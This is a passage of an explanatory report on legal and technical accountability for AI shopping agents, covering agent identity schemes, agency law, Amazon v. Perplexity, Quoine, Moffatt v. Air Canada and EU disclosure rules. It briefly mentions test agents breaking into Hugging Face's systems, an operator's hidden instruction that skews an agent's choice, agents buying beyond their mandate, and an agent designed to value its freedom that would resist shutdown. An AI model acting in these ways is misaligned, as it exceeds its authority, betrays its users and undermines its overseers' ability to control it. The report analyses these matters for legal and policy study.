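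The best-known scheme of this kind, World ID, scans people's irises to check that each person registers only once. It launched in 2023, before the paper appeared, and reached the United States in 2025. Payment companies have mostly worked on identifying agents instead. The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* reports that ten digital wallets are adopting a "Know-Your-Agent" scheme, which gives each agent a digital identity and certifies what it may do. A shop that receives such a certificate knows which agent it is dealing with, but not whether the agent's owner wants the shoes.

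The US standards agency NIST is still working out the basic requirements, including how to tell agents from people and establish who delegated to them. It asked for comments on a concept paper in February 2026 and received about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026).

### Labels that people fill in themselves

CME Group's tag and the European fields depend on what trading firms declare. CME Group's rules require the clearing firms that guarantee trades to check with their clients that the tag is correct. An exchange could also look for "manual" orders that arrive faster than a person could enter them, such as fifty a second. But this check would miss a program that waits a few seconds between orders.

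People may also have a reason to lie. Godazgar and colleagues found that bargainers offer worse terms to players labelled "AI", so an agent that declares itself may cost its principal money. Self-declared labels are more credible on a supervised exchange, where a trading firm risks a penalty for a false label, than on an open website, where an anonymous shopper risks little.

### Agents that use a person's own browser

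Some agents operate the user's own browser, where she has already signed in, rather than connecting to a shop through a special channel. They click the same buttons she would, and the shop sees her account, her device and her saved card. By CME Group's test, such a purchase would be automated, but the shop has no declaration to rely on and may not be able to tell it from one she made herself.

AP2 doesn't solve this problem, because it only works when both sides use it. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a wider standard for online shopping, forbids a shop to complete a checkout without a checkout mandate once the shop and the agent's platform have both activated AP2. The rule doesn't apply when an agent uses the ordinary website. eBay's ban on orders without human review has the same problem, because eBay first has to notice that an agent placed the order.

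Proof of identity also does not show who made a decision. Biometric Update reports that NIST has seen people share too many of their credentials with their agents. The identity company iProov is concerned about agents that have a valid passkey, a cryptographic replacement for a password, when nobody has checked what the user wanted them to do. The passkey links the session to her account but does not show whether she or her agent chose the shoes.

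A separate login for agents would let a shop distinguish an agent's actions from the customer's, provided that she doesn't give the agent her own password. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a protocol in which an agent can begin as a guest, and the customer then decides whether it may only read her account or also change it. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* also lists payments as a possible later addition.

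### Approval without reading

A correct record of a person's approval may show little about how she decided. A woman who studies a shopping cart for ten minutes leaves the same signature as one who taps "approve" after a second. The second woman, like the employee who approves 300 purchases an hour, is recorded as having made a choice she never considered. Asking for approval more often could make this worse, and NIST's Ryan Galluzzo warns against "consent exhaustion".

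AP2's payment mandate has an optional field for risk signals that the trusted surface collects at the time of signing. This field could perhaps record how long the cart was on the screen. One second would be strong evidence that the signer did not read a long list of conditions, but ten minutes would not establish that she did, since she might not have been looking at the screen.

A decision log like the one Cranefield and Oren propose would be more useful, especially if it also recorded the changes she made. An investigator could then see how much of the choice was hers, though the log would be longer and more intrusive than a signature. Without the log, a court can use the signature to help decide whether she must pay, but not to establish whether she or the agent weighed up the purchase.

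## Court rulings and statutes on acts by agents

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and company directors. A court cannot simply apply it to decide whether a woman must pay for what her software agent bought, because American lawyers define agency as a relationship between two persons. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, one person agrees that the other will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents to do so.

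A shopping program is not a person in law and cannot consent, so the Restatement's comments classify programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the comment includes the qualifier "at present", which leaves room for a different rule later. The Restatement also defines "person" to include any entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A legislature could therefore make software a person under this definition by giving it that capacity, as legislatures have done for companies.

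Scholars disagree about whether agency law suits autonomous software. Some of those Kolt reviews argue that it suits such software well, because it already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to disobey. Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops helping when it is most needed, because a principal is not liable for acts outside the authority she gave or appeared to give.

Suppose the woman authorises a bid of up to 200 for a chair, and a human assistant bids 800. The seller does not know the limit, but the woman has done nothing to suggest that the assistant may bid so much. She can refuse to pay, and the seller can sue the assistant for claiming authority he did not have. If the law treated a program the same way, she could still refuse, but the seller would have nobody to sue. Calling software an agent could therefore create the responsibility gap that philosophers worry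 about. The woman would find it harder to disown the bid if the law called the program her tool.

### Which tools of agency law carry over

Kolt uses agency law as a guide for people who design and regulate AI agents, but does not claim that it already binds them. The law's rules on authority carry over fairly well to AI agents. A human agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants from her instructions, and must sometimes ask her. An agent told to "get a good deal" on a chair, with no budget and no idea what the chair is worth to her, has good reason to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, because that makes them more likely to ask for clarification.

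The duty of loyalty forbids a human agent to profit secretly from the principal's business, help the other side, compete with the principal or exploit the principal's confidential information. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. Conflicts of interest more often come from the company that operates the agent, as with the shopping agent whose operator had added a hidden instruction to favour one kettle. A human buying on someone else's behalf would breach the duty by taking such an instruction from a kettle manufacturer. If the duty applied to software agents, it would have to bind the operator.

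Loyalty is harder to define when one company supplies the agents on both sides of a sale, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. Human agents can handle such conflicts by getting consent from all their principals, but Kolt considers this impractical for a system with thousands or millions of users.

Agency law also lets an agent appoint a sub-agent to do part of the work if he reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when he cannot reach her. He is then responsible to her for what the sub-agent does. A program's mandate can easily state whether it may hire other programs. Making the program responsible for them is harder, because it has no money of its own to pay for a sub-agent's mistakes. Kolt also asks whether a sub-agent should report only to the agent that hired it or to the human principal as well.

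### Which tools fail

Commissions, profit shares and bonuses may fail to motivate software. Kolt cites Lemley and Casey's observation that robots maximise whatever their programmers tell them to, which need not include money. The philosopher Matthew Oliver adds that a program designed to care about its own resources would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. Pay also does not correct incompetence. A customer-service program will not answer an unfamiliar question better because it is offered a reward.

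Agents are also hard to punish. A principal can revoke an agent's authority, although this may harm her business if it depends on the agent. Fines and prison do not deter a program that has nothing to lose. Designers could try to make an agent value its freedom, but it would then have a reason to resist being switched off. Kolt mentions a partial answer from Jacob and Shapira, who argue that companies that make AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage. The threat of punishment can therefore still work if the law applies it to the company.

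Monitoring becomes harder because agents may act faster than anyone can check. Other agents could check them, but can fail in the same ways. Legal responsibility therefore has to rest with a person or firm behind the agent, and courts have begun to assign it case by case.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first US appeals court to consider how anti-hacking law applies to such software dealt with Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional shopping assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how it works, which proved decisive:

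1. The user tells the assistant to find an item on Amazon.com.
2. Her browser, which runs on her own computer, fetches a page from Amazon's servers.
3. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next.
5. The assistant carries out the instructions in her browser, which exchanges any further data with Amazon.

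Perplexity's servers choose the steps, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar Californian statute. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damage.

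In March 2026 a district court in California granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Perplexity's assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) reports that the court saw strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission. Users had given permission, but Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under an earlier ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a platform can shut out a third party even when users willingly share their passwords with it. The injunction never took effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

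On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, so the judges had to identify a person who did so. They found that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and that Perplexity did not gain access through the assistant by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. They concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The assistant could not do so itself because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

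The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court there had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers and had focused on whether it had permission. They found a closer parallel in a case about a browser extension that collected data already on users' computers. Comet's assistant does more than that extension did, but neither company's servers contacted the website's servers.

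They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule matters in a civil suit like this one because the same words define both the civil violation and the crime. They feared that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

### How narrow the ruling is

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win these two claims on the evidence so far, and sent the case back to the district court. Its holding covers the meaning of "access" in the federal statute, as applied to this assistant's dealings with this website. The California claim failed for the same reason. The judges expressly declined to set general rules for AI agents or to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort (civil wrongs). They added in a footnote that Amazon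 could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

That footnote could prove important because a ban on agents in a shop's terms, like eBay's, may still have force after the Amazon ruling. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a data company that persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not unauthorised access. The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

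Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reported. A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant and left it unclear when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

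The association has a point about control, because the user picks the goal but Perplexity's servers pick the clicks. Calling the assistant a tool therefore does not settle whose tool it is. The judges decided the matter based on whose computer connected to Amazon. If a rival company ran an identical assistant in a browser on its own servers, the same request would lead to the same clicks and the same purchase, but the company's computers would make the connection. Both law firms consider that design riskier, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether it would change the result.

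The location of the connection is relevant under a statute about breaking into computers, but it is a poor way to decide who should be responsible for a bad purchase, because moving the browser does not change who chose the item.

Ticketmaster won a case against RMG in 2007. As the law professor Eric Goldman reads the facts, in comments published with McCarthy's article, RMG supplied ticket-buying software that brokers operated themselves with some continuing help from RMG. Goldman expects courts to examine what an agent's supplier does for its users, and to treat the supplier as the actor once its involvement passes a threshold that nobody has yet defined.

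The ruling may also expose users to more legal risk. The judges wanted to spare users criminal liability, but identified them as the people who access the site, so they are the obvious people to sue if a shop bans agents. The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren* (2021) gives users some protection under the anti-hacking statute. It held that a person who is allowed to see information does not exceed her authorised access by using it for an improper purpose. The decision is no defence to a claim that a user broke the shop's terms.

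The word "intentionally" in the statute raises a separate problem when agents do something nobody asked for. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that the intrusion probably did not violate the federal statute, partly because no human had decided to break in.

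### What the programmer knew

Contract law sometimes depends on what a party knew, which is hard to apply when programs make the contract. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used its own software to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices and left it with few orders. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for such conditions. Quoine's software then began to close the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and bought ether for them at B2C2's price.

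The customers paid B2C2 about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, which the law allows if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. No person on either side had known about the trades as they happened. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output, so the court examined the mind of the programmer. It asked whether, at any time up to the trades, he had known that such a price could only result from a mistake and had meant to exploit it. He had chosen 10 bitcoin to protect B2C2 when prices were unreliable, and had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake. The majority also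 held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had therefore breached its contract with B2C2.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. In his view, the test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test suits the script that always bids 80, because its programmer chose the number and a court can ask her why. It does not fit a language-model agent that arrives at 80 by itself, even if the agent is deterministic. The reasoning models that Dube tested repeated the same bid whenever they received the same request, but no programmer had chosen that bid. A court could instead consider what the principal knew when she gave the instruction, though an instruction such as "get a good deal" may not help much.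 Mance's test would be easier to apply, since it does not require a programmer with an opinion about the price, but traders might use it to escape bargains that were merely bad.

### A company and its chatbot

The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) did not depend on what anyone knew about the software. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

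Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for all information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to trust one less than the other. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

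The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because employers are usually responsible for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work. The decision has limited weight as a precedent because the tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts. It also concerns careless information rather than a choice made on someone's behalf. If the chatbot had sold Moffatt the wrong ticket, there would also be a question of whether a contract existed.

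### California's bar on blaming the machine

A California statute bars one version of the airline's argument. Under Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The section leaves other defences open, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. Suppose a warehouse uses an agent to direct its forklifts, and a forklift injures a visitor who has walked past a barrier. The warehouse cannot avoid liability by saying that the agent chose the route on its own. But the visitor must still prove her case, for example by showing that the warehouse was careless and that its carelessness caused her injury. If her losses are $10,000 and the jury attributes 30%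 of the fault to her, she recovers $7,000.

A developer who cannot argue that "the system did it by itself" may still revive part of that argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the system did. This is close to Matthias's argument about learning machines. A court could reply that the developer only had to foresee the general kind of harm, such as a forklift hitting a person, and not exactly how it would happen. The section does not settle how general the prediction must be, or whether the developer or the user is liable when both were careful.

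### Proposals and duties to disclose

Two proposals address agents directly, but neither was law in early October 2026. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a US proposal, was only announced on 1 October. After the Amazon ruling, a useful statute would have to specify when an agent's operator is responsible for its acts and when the user is.

The European Commission plans to present its Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Articles 26 and 27 of the proposal would let consumers choose which contracts need their confirmation. A consumer could, for instance, let an agent buy groceries without asking but require it to ask before taking out a subscription. This would give legal backing to limits that payment mandates already record. It would not help people who confirm everything without reading, and consumers would have to choose the categories before they knew what their agents might find.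 The European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on the text and could change it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not this duty. They also gave providers of generative systems already on the market a few more months to mark the systems' output in a form that software can detect. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, and those who use systems to recognise people's emotions must inform the people concerned.

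An agent that haggles with a seller by chat therefore has to be recognisable as an AI, which may cost its principal money if the seller reacts like the bargainers who made lower offers to players labelled "AI". It is less clear whether the duty covers an agent that clicks through a shop's website, because there may be no person at the other end to inform. The duty falls on the system's provider, which does not have to name the agent's principal or show what she authorised. Bloomberg Law reported that Amazon complained that Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. A general notice that an AI is present would meet only part of that complaint.

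### One purchase, several answers

Suppose a woman asks an assistant in her browser to buy a printer. Several things could go wrong, and the existing authorities would lead to different people:

| Dispute | Nearest authority | Who answers, on that reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The shop objects that the assistant entered its website | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The woman, as the person who "accesses" it |
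| The shop listed a $2,000 printer at $20 by mistake | *Quoine* | It depends on what the buying program's author knew |
| The shop's chatbot wrongly promised a refund | *Moffatt* | The shop |
| The assistant causes harm through an error | Section 1714.46 | Whichever developer, modifier or user is legally liable |

These rulings and statutes come from different legal systems and do not bind one another. None of them holds the program itself responsible. They differ mainly because they address different questions. An anti-hacking statute concerns who entered a computer, the law of mistake concerns what someone knew, and the law on careless statements concerns who owed the customer accurate information.

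In all three court cases, the court attributed the act or statement to the party the software worked for: the shopper, the trading firm and the airline. The courts did not adopt a general rule that the principal is responsible. The Ninth Circuit relied on the path of the data, and under different facts the same reasoning could attribute the act to Perplexity. The Californian section applies to developers as well as users.

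None of these decisions covers an agent that exceeds its mandate. If the assistant has a $200 limit and orders an $800 printer, a court that treats the assistant as the woman's tool might hold her to the order, as if she had pressed the wrong button. A signed mandate could change the result, because a shop that had received her $200 limit before accepting the order would struggle to claim that it believed she had agreed to pay $800.
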